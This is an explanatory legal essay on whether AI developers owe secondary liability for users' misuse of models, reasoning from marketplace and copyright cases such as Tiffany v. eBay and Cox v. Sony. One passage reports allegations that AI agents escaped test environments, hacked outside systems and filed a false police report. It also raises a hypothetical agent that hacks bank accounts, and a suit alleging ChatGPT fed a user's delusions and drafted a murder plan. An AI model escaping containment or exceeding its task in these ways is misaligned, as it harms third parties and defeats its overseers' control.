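# When AI developers should answer for misuse of their models: the comparison with online marketplaces

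## Who can be made to pay when a model is misused

Secondary liability is legal responsibility for a wrong that someone else committed. American courts have had to decide whether to impose it on many kinds of business whose customers or tenants broke the law, including dance halls, flea markets, makers of video recorders, internet providers and online marketplaces such as eBay. AI developers now face similar claims. A person may use a model to run a fraud or make a sexual image of a classmate, and the victim may want money from the model's developer as well as the user. There is little case law on such claims so far, and much of the argument about them borrows from older disputes, including those over counterfeit goods on marketplaces.

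In a counterfeit sale, a seller lists a fake on a marketplace, the marketplace shows the listing to buyers, and the brand owner bears the loss. The best-known dispute of this kind led to *Tiffany (NJ) Inc. v. eBay Inc.* (2010), in which the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on the jeweller Tiffany's complaint that people were using eBay to sell counterfeit Tiffany merchandise. When a model is misused, a user wants to wrong a third party. The user often reaches the model through a deployer, a business that builds a product on someone else's model and offers it to users. The developer is the company or group that trains the model and either offers it as a service or releases its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The victim usually has no dealings with the user, the deployer or the developer. Like the counterfeit seller, the misusing user is the direct wrongdoer,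 the person who commits the wrong.

A marketplace deals directly with its sellers, but an AI developer may reach users only through another company that deploys its model. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026), a study of users who generate child sexual abuse images, finds that liability is harder to establish for the developer of the underlying model because it is further removed from the user. Often, though, one company is both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, there may be no company between the user and the victim when the misuse occurs.

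### Why victims sue the company in the middle

A victim can in principle always sue the direct wrongdoer, but in practice this often fails. Online sellers of counterfeits are hard to locate, and suing them one at a time usually costs more than it recovers, according to *Tiffany v. eBay* (2012), a law journal article on the eBay litigation. CALI's *Indirect Infringement*, a chapter of a copyright casebook, adds that the direct wrongdoer may be unable to pay the damages. It gives the example of a flea market where stallholders sold pirated music, and where suing the operator was more practical for the copyright owner than suing each stallholder. Suing individuals may also achieve little when there are many of them. In *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026), a case about music piracy by an internet provider's subscribers, the Supreme Court accepted that pursuing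 each infringer "does little to stem the tide".

These reasons apply unevenly to models. A fraudster who works from abroad under a false name is as hard to find as any counterfeit seller. Police usually find people who commit serious violence, but few of those people could pay damages for a death. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026) reported multiple lawsuits in which plaintiffs claim that OpenAI could have prevented a mass shooting. Brand owners can usually see that a marketplace was involved, as Tiffany could by looking at the listings on eBay. But someone whose bank login was stolen with a model's help may never learn that AI was involved, as *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) pointed out.

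This explains why plaintiffs want the company in the middle to pay, but not whether it ought to. In S.D.N.Y.'s *Tiffany (NJ) Inc. et al v. eBay Inc* (2008), the trial judge wrote that what mattered under existing law was whether eBay kept serving sellers it knew, or had reason to know, were trading in fakes, not whether eBay or Tiffany could police the site more efficiently. Without some such limit, it is hard to say where the search for a defendant who can pay would stop. Landes and Lichtman (2003), in *Indirect Liability for Copyright Infringement*, asked whether makers of photocopiers and personal computers should pay for the copying that people do on them. For an AI model, the equivalents include the firms that rent out computing power and those that make the chips.

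### The kinds of liability

Direct liability is responsibility for one's own wrong, so a man who punches his neighbour must pay for the injury. Secondary liability covers people who did not commit the wrong. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide for criminal lawyers, gives the example of an accomplice who helps to plan a burglary. Criminal courts generally require proof that the accomplice meant the crime to succeed. Claims for money are civil claims, for which the requirements vary more.

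Contributory liability is secondary liability for helping or encouraging a wrong with the required state of mind. In a case in the CALI casebook, a dealer sold blank cassettes cut to exact running times, such as 27 minutes and 45 seconds, which counterfeiters needed to copy commercial albums. He knew that several of his customers were counterfeiters, and the court found him liable even though he copied nothing himself. The main dispute is over what the helper must know or intend. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), lower courts had long held parties liable if they knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it, until *Cox* required intent in copyright cases.

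Someone can be vicariously liable for a wrong they didn't know about if they could have supervised it and profited from it. The familiar example is an employer who pays for damage that a delivery driver does on his round. Courts later extended this liability to businesses that employ nobody involved, a development the casebook covers through two groups of older decisions. A dance hall owner who controlled the premises and made money from the crowd that came to hear a band was liable for the band's unlicensed songs. A landlord was not liable for a tenant's infringing sales when he knew nothing about them and exercised no control over the premises.

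In a negligence claim, the claimant must prove that the defendant caused harm by failing to take reasonable care, as when a shopkeeper leaves a spill on the floor and a customer slips. Strict liability requires no proof of fault. Van der Merwe and his co-authors mention keeping wild animals and storing explosives in populated areas as examples. If a tiger escapes and hurts someone, its owner must pay even if the cage was well built.

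A negligence claim, unlike a contributory or vicarious claim, charges the developer with its own carelessness, such as releasing a model without testing how easily people could abuse it. The user's wrong then bears on whether the developer caused the harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts now tend to treat misuse by a third party as an "intervening cause" that ends the defendant's responsibility if the defendant could not have foreseen it. They add that foreseeability is a pliable concept and that states may well differ. *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on tracing fault in AI systems, holds that a user's malicious prompt can become the superseding cause of the harm, which displaces the developer's part in it, but that the developer's negligence in making a tool so easy to exploit may still support contributory liability.

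### Misuse, error and agents that exceed their instructions

A person misuses a model when they use it to wrong a third party. AI systems also harm people without anyone intending it, and those cases need a different analysis.

Sometimes the system makes a mistake. A self-driving car operating autonomously struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, though no one had used the car to hurt her. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and instead charged the distracted backup driver, according to Just Security. In other cases an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself over many steps, does something its user never asked for. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a user who tells a model to make money, and the model hacks into bank accounts. They contrast this with a bad actor who uses a model to write a computer worm, and who could not have done so if the developer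 had added reasonable safeguards. The damage might be similar in both cases, but in the second a person intended it.

By late 2026 the bank-account example no longer looked far-fetched. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in a California court. They allege that hundreds of OpenAI agents escaped their test environments in July and hacked into an outside platform. They also allege that AI agents, acting without human control, tried to break into a university's digital library and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

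Marketplace law helps little in such a case, because a claimant who relies on secondary liability must first prove that someone else committed the wrong, and there is no equivalent of the seller of counterfeit goods. *Operational Agency* makes the related argument that existing theories fail because the system's autonomous action leaves the company too far removed from the harm for a claimant to prove the required state of mind. The comparison with marketplaces therefore applies only to misuse.

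It is not always clear whether a harm comes from misuse or from a fault in the product. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a suit alleging that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then drew up a "personalized plan" to help her murder him. If the allegations are right, the plan is a case of misuse, since she wanted him dead, but feeding her delusions looks more like a fault in the product. The law firm Akerman notes a similar ambiguity in claims over illegal content, where the output could be considered the user's act or the tool's. A workable test seems to be whether a person intended the act that wronged the victim. This will sort most cases, but some, like the North Carolina one, will fall partly on each side.

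### Intent, knowledge and control

Courts decide marketplace cases mainly on what the company intended, knew and controlled. As the law firm Sunstein explains in *Going Once, Going Twice*, the test in the eBay case makes a service provider liable for contributory trademark infringement if it has sufficient control over the infringing conduct and either intentionally induces the infringement or keeps supplying someone it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing. The appeals court found that eBay had enough control and had not induced infringement, so the outcome depended on what it knew or had reason to know.

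Intent is easiest to prove from what a company tells its customers. Inducement means actively encouraging others to commit the wrong, for example by advertising a product for that use. A developer that marketed an image model for undressing photographs of real people would fit that description. Intent is harder to prove for a general-purpose model. According to Just Security's guide, the many lawful uses of generative AI make it difficult to show that a developer intended the unlawful ones. Some models do exist for an unlawful purpose. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* describes image models, found especially on the darknet, that people have altered to produce child sexual abuse images. It is less clear whether intent can be attributed to the developer of the original model or only to the person who altered it. Knowledge can also support a finding of intent.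 Justice Sotomayor, writing separately in *Cox*, used the example of someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it. A court could find that he intended to aid the shooting even if he did not desire it.

The difficulty with knowledge is how specific it must be. Anyone who runs a large marketplace knows that some sellers cheat, and many AI companies openly acknowledge that people may misuse their models. Specific knowledge goes further and means knowing of a particular wrong or wrongdoer, such as one listing or one account. A marketplace typically gets it from a brand owner's complaint, but how a developer would get it is less obvious. The developer may hold a record of an incriminating conversation that no employee has read, or an automated filter may have flagged the conversation along with thousands of harmless ones. It is unsettled whether either amounts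 to knowing. A developer could also be wilfully blind, which means believing that a wrong is likely and taking deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. If a developer stopped keeping records, a court would have to decide whether it was protecting its users' privacy or avoiding learning of misuse.

Control over a marketplace means, roughly, the power to remove a listing or expel a seller. Akerman's list for AI companies is longer and includes setting terms of service, suspending users, monitoring usage logs and adjusting the model's behaviour. Most of these powers depend on the model being hosted, meaning that it runs on its provider's computers. *A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that hosting a model probably lets a company apply guardrails against infringing outputs, and that charging for access may supply the financial interest that vicarious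 liability also requires. Akerman is more cautious about the financial interest, because the link between the wrong and the profit may be weak if wrongful uses are a tiny share of the total and the company cannot tell them apart from lawful ones. It is also unclear whether being able to train a model to refuse a type of request amounts to controlling what a particular user does with it.

### From trademarks to violence

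The marketplace cases mainly concern trademark and copyright, while model misuse also includes fraud, sexual images, hacking and violence, so there is reason to be careful about applying marketplace rules to AI developers. Even within intellectual property, a rule from one area may not apply in another. *Cox* is a copyright decision, and Bernstein, Bannigan and colleagues, in *Rethinking Contributory Trademark Infringement After Cox Communications*, treat its effect on trademark law as a serious open problem.

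The remedies also differ, because copyright owners can claim statutory damages under the Copyright Act and victims of AI-assisted fraud cannot. Instead of damages based on actual loss, a copyright owner can choose statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. These sums add up quickly across many works, which helps explain why record companies thought an internet provider worth suing.

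In other respects, a victim of misuse may start from a stronger position than a brand owner. Tort law, the part of civil law that compensates people for injuries, already gives everyone a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people's bodies or property. A person injured in an attack can invoke that duty. Someone whose face appears in a fabricated sexual image would find a tort claim harder to make, because the duties that protect reputation and feelings are more limited, as van der Merwe and colleagues note.

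### The positions

Disagreement about what developers should owe comes down to five main positions.

- Developers should answer only for misuse they intend, either because they encouraged it or because they built the model for it, which is the rule that *Cox* applies to copyright.
- Developers should answer once they have specific knowledge of a misuse and continue to serve the person responsible, much as FindLaw's *Tiffany (NJ) Inc. v. eBay Inc* (2010) summarises the rule for marketplaces.
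- Developers should answer for misuse that they had the power to stop and from which they profited, whether or not they knew of it.
- Developers should answer when they fail to take reasonable care against misuse that they could have foreseen.
- Legislatures should settle the matter by statute, through strict liability or through a safe harbour, meaning protection from liability for developers that meet stated conditions.

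## The view that developers should answer only for misuse they intend

Most people who use a general-purpose AI model do so lawfully, and supporters of an intent rule think its developer should not be liable for what the others choose to do. If a man asks a chatbot for an email that will trick pensioners out of their savings, he, not the developer, has decided to defraud them. Under an intent rule, the developer would answer for his fraud only if it had encouraged such uses or built the model for them.

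The case for this view is partly about fairness to developers and partly about protecting lawful users. A company that must pay whenever it fails to stop a wrong has good reason to turn away anyone who looks risky. An internet provider might disconnect a whole household because one person in it pirates music. A developer might train its model to refuse malware questions from people who defend hospital networks, because they word their questions much as attackers do. Lyons (2026), in *Sony Loss Strengthens Sony Standard in Cox ISP Copyright Decision*, welcomed the Supreme Court's *Cox* ruling on related grounds, writing that it protects innovation by focusing liability on those most responsible for the harm.

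An intent rule is also fairly easy to follow. Liability depends on the company's own conduct, such as how it advertised and what it designed, so the company can judge its legal risk without reading its customers' conversations. Courts can often dismiss a weak claim before the defendant has spent much on lawyers. The law professor Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, disagreed with the Court's approach in *Cox* but counted the rule's clarity among its few benefits.

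### From silent film to file sharing

The intent rule comes from copyright law. In *Kalem Co. v. Harper Brothers* (1911), a film company had filmed scenes from the novel *Ben-Hur* without permission and sold copies to dealers. Theatre owners, not Kalem, committed the infringement at issue by showing the film to paying audiences. The Supreme Court still held Kalem liable because it had advertised the film for that use. The justices contrasted Kalem with a liquor seller who merely knows or supposes that the buyer plans to use the liquor unlawfully. Earlier courts had not thought that enough to make the seller responsible.

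Kalem's advertising made its purpose obvious. In *Sony Corp. of America v. Universal City Studios* (1984), Universal and Disney had sued Sony over the Betamax, a home video recorder, and the Supreme Court had to decide whether a company could be liable simply for selling a product that some buyers would use to infringe copyright. The Court borrowed a patent law rule about staple articles, meaning ordinary goods with many uses. It held that selling copying equipment is not contributory infringement if the equipment is capable of substantial non-infringing uses.

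Recording a television programme to watch later was one such use. The four main American sports leagues testified that they did not object to it, and the children's presenter Mister Rogers said he was glad that parents could record his programme and watch it with their children. The decision was still close. Ochoa recounts that the justices first voted 5–4 against Sony, and that the result changed when Justice O'Connor switched sides.

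In *MGM Studios v. Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court limited the protection it had given Sony. Grokster and StreamCast distributed software that people used to copy files from one another's computers. Their predecessor, Napster, had run a central index of available music and shut down after losing in court. Grokster and StreamCast designed their software to work without one, and had no control over the software once people had downloaded it. An appeals court thought that *Sony* protected them because the software had lawful uses. The Supreme Court disagreed, because *Sony* stopped courts from inferring a bad purpose from the product alone but left them free to consider other evidence of purpose.

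The Court found three kinds of evidence against the two companies. They had tried to attract former Napster users, a group known to want pirated music. Neither had tried to develop filters or other ways of reducing infringement. Both earned money by showing advertisements to users, so their revenue grew as people used the software more. The Court added that the lack of filters would not have been enough by itself to make them liable.

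### *Cox v. Sony*

The record companies that sued Cox had no such advertisements, so they relied on what Cox knew. Cox provides internet access to about 6 million subscribers. Over roughly two years, the record companies' agent sent it 163,148 notices, each identifying a connection that someone had apparently used to share copyrighted music.

Cox's policy was to warn a subscriber after the second of these notices about an account. After further notices it cut off access until the subscriber responded, and later until the subscriber phoned and heard a warning. After 13 notices, Cox could end the service. It did so for only 32 subscribers during the period in dispute, while terminating hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills.

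The record companies pointed to statements by Cox employees who resented the notices and did not want to lose subscribers' payments by acting on them. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified in the notices. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion for 10,017 works, or just under $100,000 each. On appeal, the Fourth Circuit threw out the award and a separate finding of vicarious liability, but upheld the finding that Cox was contributorily liable because it had kept providing internet service to people it knew would infringe.

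On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed that ruling. All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable, and Justice Thomas wrote for seven of them. He held that a service provider is contributorily liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement, which a copyright owner can prove only by showing that the provider induced infringement or that the service was tailored to it. A service counts as tailored when customers could not put it to any lawful use that is substantial or that matters commercially. Cox had not encouraged anyone to pirate music, internet access has many other uses, and knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it did not amount to intent.

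Thomas's main reason was that the Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement. Congress usually says so when it wants such liability, so the Court was reluctant to go beyond its own precedents. He did not think the statutory safe harbour for providers who terminate repeat infringers changed this.

Ochoa found the reasoning thin. Appeals courts had for over 50 years held companies liable for knowingly making a material contribution to infringement, and Thomas did not discuss their decisions. He supported the idea that there are only two routes to liability by citing Justice Ginsburg's concurring opinion in *Grokster*. That opinion represented the views of only three justices, and Ginsburg did not write that there were no other routes. These criticisms of the opinion are fair, although the rule could still be a good one. They mean that a judge considering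 an intent rule for AI-assisted fraud or violence will find little in *Cox* about why such a rule would be desirable.

### Justice Sotomayor's alternative

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to limiting liability to inducement and tailored services. She would have kept a third basis, aiding and abetting, which judges developed to hold people liable for helping others commit wrongs. It also requires intent, but a court can sometimes infer that intent from what the helper knew, as in her example of the person who hands over a gun.

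To show what was wrong with the majority's rule, she imagined a customer who tells an internet provider that he needs a new connection because another company cut him off after years of piracy. Under the majority's rule, the provider can sell him one without risking liability. She added that Cox was now free to abandon its policy on infringement.

Sotomayor relied on two recent decisions about aiding and abetting. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the plaintiffs said that social media companies had aided an ISIS attack by hosting the group's propaganda and promoting it through their algorithms. The Court held that an aider must consciously and culpably take part in the wrong so as to help it succeed. It found that the companies had not given ISIS any special treatment and that the link between their services and the attack was too weak to make them liable.

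In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico sued American gun manufacturers over guns that had reached drug cartels. The Court had little doubt that some sales were illegal and that the manufacturers knew this. But Mexico did not identify particular illegal sales. The manufacturers also sold through distributors they did not control, and Mexico had not plausibly alleged that they knew which dealers were supplying the cartels.

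Sotomayor thought Cox knew too little by these standards. A notice identified an internet connection but not the person using it, so the infringer could have been anyone in the house or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. Cox also supplied smaller regional providers with thousands of customers of their own, which put it in much the same position as a gun manufacturer that sells through a distributor.

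*Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson* may matter more than *Cox* for the misuse of AI, because they concern violence rather than copying. How they would apply probably depends on whether the developer serves users directly or through a deployer. A developer that supplies its model through a deployer resembles the gun manufacturer, since it may know that some of the deployer's customers are fraudsters without knowing which. A developer that runs its own chatbot can tell which account sent a request, and the user may have typed out exactly what he plans to do. This situation is closer to that of Sotomayor's shop, although a shop assistant hears what the customer says, while the developer's employees may never read the chat.

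The majority's rule would protect the developer in both situations unless it had encouraged the misuse or tailored the model to it. People who say that developers should answer only for misuse they intend could therefore mean either of two different rules. Sotomayor's version gradually becomes a rule based on knowledge as the knowledge gets more specific. Only Thomas's version, which stays based on intent however specific the knowledge is, gives developers real certainty.

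### Products and services

Ochoa objects mainly that the Court treated a service like a product. Sony sold a recorder and then had no further involvement with the buyer. It knew that some buyers would infringe, but could not tell which. A service provider continues to deal with its customers, and may learn that a particular one is using the service to infringe. Ochoa argues that the Court should have addressed whether the provider must then stop serving that customer.

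Before *Cox*, this difference was a weak point in the defence of AI developers. OpenAI and Microsoft relied on *Sony* when the New York Times sued them over infringement by users of their models. In April 2025 Judge Stein, a federal trial judge in New York, let the contributory claim proceed. He noted that the two companies, unlike Sony, had an ongoing relationship with their users when the infringement happened. On this reasoning, offering a hosted model is legally riskier than releasing an open-weight one, because a developer that publishes its weights may have no ongoing relationship with its users. This is awkward, because a developer that keeps the control needed to update its model and suspend abusive users would be worse off than one that gives that control up.

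*Cox* seems to have removed most of this problem from contributory claims in copyright. Cox had a continuing relationship with its subscribers, whom it billed monthly and could disconnect, but it still won. A plaintiff might try to distinguish the case by arguing that an internet provider sees little of what its customers do. Thomas mentioned Cox's limited knowledge and its lack of direct control over how people use the service, but the rule he stated does not depend on either.

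Ochoa's point still has force as a criticism of the rule itself. Supporters of the rule can reply that being able to cut off a customer does not make a company responsible for what he does. An electricity company can disconnect a counterfeiter, but few people would blame it for what he prints. This reply is good for electricity and reasonable for internet access, but it is less convincing for a hosted model, because the developer's own computers generate the fraudulent email or fake image.

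### Rulings since *Cox*

Online marketplaces were among the first to benefit. *eBay Defeats Contributory Copyright Claim*, on Eric Goldman's blog, describes a suit by a copyright owner named Lee, who said that karaoke machines listed on eBay contained his songs. eBay apparently removed the listings he reported, but he wanted it to keep the machines off the site permanently. In *Lee v. SBS* (July 2026), a federal court in California dismissed his claim. The court held that eBay did not induce infringement by knowingly leaving up listings it could have removed, and that Lee had not alleged that eBay lacked substantial lawful uses. In August, for similar reasons, the court dismissed his claim against Google over YouTube videos.

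These cases are weak evidence of how much *Cox* changed. Lee had no lawyer, and courts had routinely rejected demands like his before *Cox*. According to the post on Eric Goldman's blog, the main difference may be that eBay won early, when under the old law it might have had to pay for a much longer defence. *Cox* had a clearer effect on the internet provider Grande. In 2024 an appeals court had ruled against Grande under a standard that makes a provider liable if it knows of specific infringing material and fails to take simple measures available against it. In April 2026 the Supreme Court vacated that decision and told the lower court to reconsider it in light of *Cox*.

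Some judges have read *Cox* more narrowly. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026), a law firm's review of early decisions, describes a suit in which a photographer's company alleged that Twitter, now X, did nothing after receiving more than 100 takedown notices. Six days after *Cox*, a federal court in California let the company's claims go ahead because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. This ruling is hard to reconcile with Thomas's opinion, which held that knowledge and inaction together do not show intent. If other courts follow it, a developer with a poor system for handling complaints will be safer than one with no system.

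Plaintiffs suing AI companies have mostly given up claims based on knowledge. In June 2026 the New York Times dropped its contributory claim against OpenAI, according to *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026), a post on Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright suits. Concord Music had already dropped its secondary claims against Anthropic. In August, Judge Stein dismissed with prejudice the newspapers' claims over infringement by users, so they cannot bring them again, according to the order quoted in the same blog's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026). The newspapers had agreed to the dismissal, so he did not have to decide whether the claims would have failed.

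The Times had also wanted to add a claim that Microsoft built a computing platform specifically for training OpenAI's models. That claim concerns OpenAI's own alleged copying, with Microsoft one step further back as OpenAI's supplier. Stein refused permission because the newspapers had not shown good cause for changing their complaints. His ruling leaves open whether a platform built for one customer can count as tailored.

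Claims based on promotion have done better. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued the Chinese company MiniMax over Hailuo AI, a tool that generates images and short videos. *AI companies lean on Cox opinion in seeking dismissal* (Robertson, 2026) reported that one of the defendants cited *Cox* within weeks of that decision, but in May 2026 the judge let the contributory claim proceed. Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that MiniMax had allegedly advertised Hailuo with generated pictures and videos of the studios' characters and paid Instagram users to do the same. The court considered these affirmative steps to induce infringement.

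Midjourney, which makes an image generator, has asked a different judge of the same California court to reject a similar claim. The studios replied that *Cox* does not rule out claims that a company intentionally promoted infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. Midjourney answered in an August brief that nothing the studios describe amounts to clear and affirmative encouragement, according to MLex's summary, *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026).

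A court has also allowed a claim about a tailored tool to proceed. In *Nazemian v. NVIDIA* (May 2026), authors sued the chip maker NVIDIA over a software toolkit that companies use to build language models. The toolkit has many lawful uses, so they based their claim on a few scripts inside it, which allegedly only downloaded and prepared a dataset containing pirated books. The court found it plausible that the scripts had no lawful use. Both this ruling and the one against MiniMax came at a stage when judges assume the plaintiff's allegations are true, and neither company has yet been found liable.

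### What would show a developer's intent

Marketing is the easiest evidence of intent to use. MiniMax called Hailuo a "Hollywood studio in your pocket", which is fairly harmless, but its advertisements allegedly showed characters it had no licence to use. According to the law firm Offit Kurman, the company also sponsored tutorials that showed users how to make such clips. For other kinds of misuse, comparable evidence would be an advertisement for a voice-cloning service that shows a fake call to someone's grandmother, or an image app paying influencers to demonstrate it on photographs of celebrities.

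Executives' public statements may count as well. IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* (2024) covers a suit by artists against several makers of image generators. The judge had accepted comments by the chief executive of one defendant, Stability AI, as support for a plausible claim. Another defendant, Runway, argued that Stability's executive could not speak for it. The judge let the claims against Runway continue too, partly because people could type the artists' names into its products and get imitations of their work. That ruling came before *Cox*, and a court today might want more evidence that Runway itself had encouraged infringement.

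Presets are harder to classify. In her account of *Grokster*, Sotomayor noted that instructing people how to infringe can be an active step towards inducement. A button labelled "remove clothes" comes close to an instruction, unlike a blank text box that accepts the same request, because users learn from the label what the product is for and don't have to work out how to do it. A court might have more difficulty with a gallery of popular prompts that the company's software assembles from what users type, particularly if employees have seen what is in it.

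Internal messages could help either side, depending on what they show. Messages from Cox employees who did not want to act on notices showed indifference to piracy, which was not enough for the record companies to win. If a developer's staff had discussed how to attract people whom a rival had banned for making fake nudes, their messages would look much more like the pursuit of Napster's former users. On the reasoning in *Grokster*, missing safeguards can strengthen other evidence of a bad purpose but cannot establish one alone. Under this view, a developer would therefore not be liable merely for releasing a general-purpose model without any safety testing.

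The obvious example of a tailored model is a "nudify" tool, which turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. Even for this tool, the test may be hard to meet. The developer could say that adults use it on pictures of themselves, or of partners who have agreed to it. Under *Sony*, the product only has to be capable of substantial lawful uses, whatever most customers do with it. A court might well find these uses too minor to count. If it did not, the victim would have to prove inducement, most likely from the advertising. In copyright, Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Cox Communications decision continues to wipe out contributory infringement claims in lawsuits* (2026) predicts that claims about specially designed technology will almost certainly fail because the technology has substantial lawful uses.

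Much also depends on whether a court examines the whole product or one part of it. If courts follow the approach in *Nazemian*, a nudify feature inside an ordinary photo editor could count as tailored even though the editor as a whole does not. If they examine only the whole product, a developer could avoid liability for a harmful feature by bundling it with useful ones.

If someone retrains a general open-weight image model until it is good for little except making fake nudes, that person has made the tailored tool. The original developer supplied a model with many lawful uses, so it would not have to answer for the misuse unless it had promoted the altered version.

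### Does the rule suit other wrongs?

Under an intent rule, the developer of a general-purpose chatbot with ordinary marketing would have almost no secondary liability, however serious the harm. Supporters can accept this for the sake of lawful users, and can say that the victim still has a claim against the wrongdoer. That claim is often worth little when the wrongdoer is abroad, unknown or penniless.

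*Cox* gives only limited support for extending the rule this far. Thomas's argument from the silence of the Copyright Act does not carry over to ordinary injury claims, where judges made most of the rules and do not need to wait for Congress. Many people would also accept some unpaid copying of songs in order to have video recorders and the internet, but might not accept violence or fraud in exchange for similar benefits. *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson* are closer in subject, but in those cases the Court was deciding who counts as an accomplice, and a company can be careless without being an accomplice.

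The case for the rule therefore rests mainly on the argument about lawful users and on the value of certainty. The argument about lawful users is persuasive where the developer cannot tell good users from bad ones, because anything it does to stop the fraudster will also hinder other people. It is much less persuasive for Sotomayor's customer, who has announced what he plans to do, because refusing to serve him does not hinder lawful users.

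## The view that developers should answer once they know of a particular misuse

Supporters of a knowledge rule think that AI developers are sometimes as well placed to refuse a wrongdoer as the internet provider in Justice Sotomayor's example. Under their rule, a developer that learned a particular user was wronging people would have to stop serving him or share liability for what he did next. It would not have to search for misuse.

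The main attraction of this rule is that it bases liability on a choice the developer made. A developer with millions of users has not decided to help any one fraudster among them, but it has made that decision if its staff have read his messages and left his account open. Lawful users also lose little, because the rule gives the developer no legal reason to treat all of them as suspects. American trademark courts have applied a rule of this kind for more than four decades.

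### From look-alike capsules to flea markets

The rule comes from *Inwood v. Ives* (1982). Ives Laboratories sold a drug called Cyclospasmol in blue capsules and in blue and red ones. When its patent ran out, Inwood and other companies sold generic versions in capsules of the same colours, according to Quimbee's case brief, *Inwood Laboratories, Inc. v. Ives Laboratories, Inc*. Ives complained that some pharmacists were passing off the generic drug as Cyclospasmol. Justice O'Connor wrote for the Supreme Court that a manufacturer is liable if it induces the infringement or continues to supply someone whom it knows or has reason to know is infringing. Courts later applied this test to eBay.

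Bernstein and colleagues, in The Trademark Reporter (2026), trace the knowledge part of this test to a 1946 case. Coca-Cola had sued the manufacturer of a rival drink because some bars allegedly served it to customers who asked for Coca-Cola. The judge rejected the claim because a supplier need not refuse every customer who might pass off its goods as another brand. In *Inwood*, the Supreme Court likewise refused to hold a manufacturer liable just because it could reasonably anticipate some infringement. But the justices did not apply the knowledge test to the facts of the case, so later courts had to work out what a company must know to be liable.

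An early question was whether the test covered businesses that supply space instead of goods. In *Hard Rock Café Licensing Corp. v. Concession Services, Inc* (Judge Cudahy, 1992), private investigators had caught a trader selling counterfeit Hard Rock T-shirts at two flea markets. The markets' operator had put up a sign prohibiting illegal goods, had two security officers, and said that it cooperated with trademark owners, according to Quimbee's *Hard Rock Cafe Licensing Corp. v. Concession Services, Inc*. The appeals court held that *Inwood* applied to the operator and that wilful blindness counts as knowledge. But it sent the case back because the trial judge had said little about what the operator suspected and had concentrated on its failure to take precautions, which is negligence rather than wilful blindness.

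### What eBay knew about fake Tiffany jewellery

*Tiffany v. eBay* is the leading case on how much a marketplace has to know, partly because the trial in Manhattan's federal court produced detailed evidence. In 2004 Tiffany had 186 pieces of silver jewellery bought on eBay, inspected them, and judged 73% to be counterfeit and 5% to be definitely genuine. A second round of purchases in 2005 gave similar results.

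These figures were less reliable than they looked. The buyers used the search terms that Tiffany normally used to find fakes, and they made some purchases in the week before Valentine's Day, although the survey's design excluded holiday periods. Tiffany also stopped reporting suspicious listings to eBay during the surveys, which probably left more fakes on the site. But even eBay's own expert accepted that at least 30% of the Tiffany jewellery listed there was counterfeit. In the last six weeks of 2004 alone, 125 customers also complained.

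eBay therefore knew that it had a problem. It also had an extensive system for dealing with it. The company spent up to $20 million a year on tools to promote trust and safety, and more than 200 employees worked only on infringement. Its "fraud engine", which cost over $5 million a year, checked listings against more than 13,000 search rules. This software could catch a seller who described a bracelet as "faux tiffany", but it could not tell whether a bracelet in an ordinary listing was real. Often nobody could without holding it.

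eBay relied on brand owners to report most fakes. A brand owner filled in a form stating a good-faith belief that a listing infringed its rights. eBay's staff checked the form and removed the listing within 24 hours, and usually within 12. They also cancelled the bids and refunded the seller's fees. Tiffany reported 284,149 listings, and its own witness could not remember eBay ever refusing to remove one. eBay usually suspended sellers after a third violation, but could suspend them after the first if they seemed to have joined only to sell fakes.

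Tiffany wanted eBay to act earlier, and Tiffany's chief executive testified that there had to be a way to stop counterfeiting "before the fact, not after the fact". The company mainly proposed banning sellers from listing five or more Tiffany items, arguing that anyone with so many was almost certainly selling fakes. The judge found little support for this argument. People had sold genuine Tiffany jewellery on eBay in lots of that size, and Tiffany itself sold larger lots to corporate customers.

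eBay won at trial, and in 2010 the appeals court agreed that it was not liable for contributory infringement. General knowledge that some sellers were offering fakes was not enough. eBay needed to know which listings were infringing, or would infringe in the future. The court relied on the wording of *Inwood*, which refers to supplying "one whom" the company knows to be infringing, and on a passage in *Sony* that describes *Inwood* as a rule about identified individuals. Since eBay had removed the listings it learned about and suspended repeat offenders, it had not continued to serve anyone it knew to be a counterfeiter.

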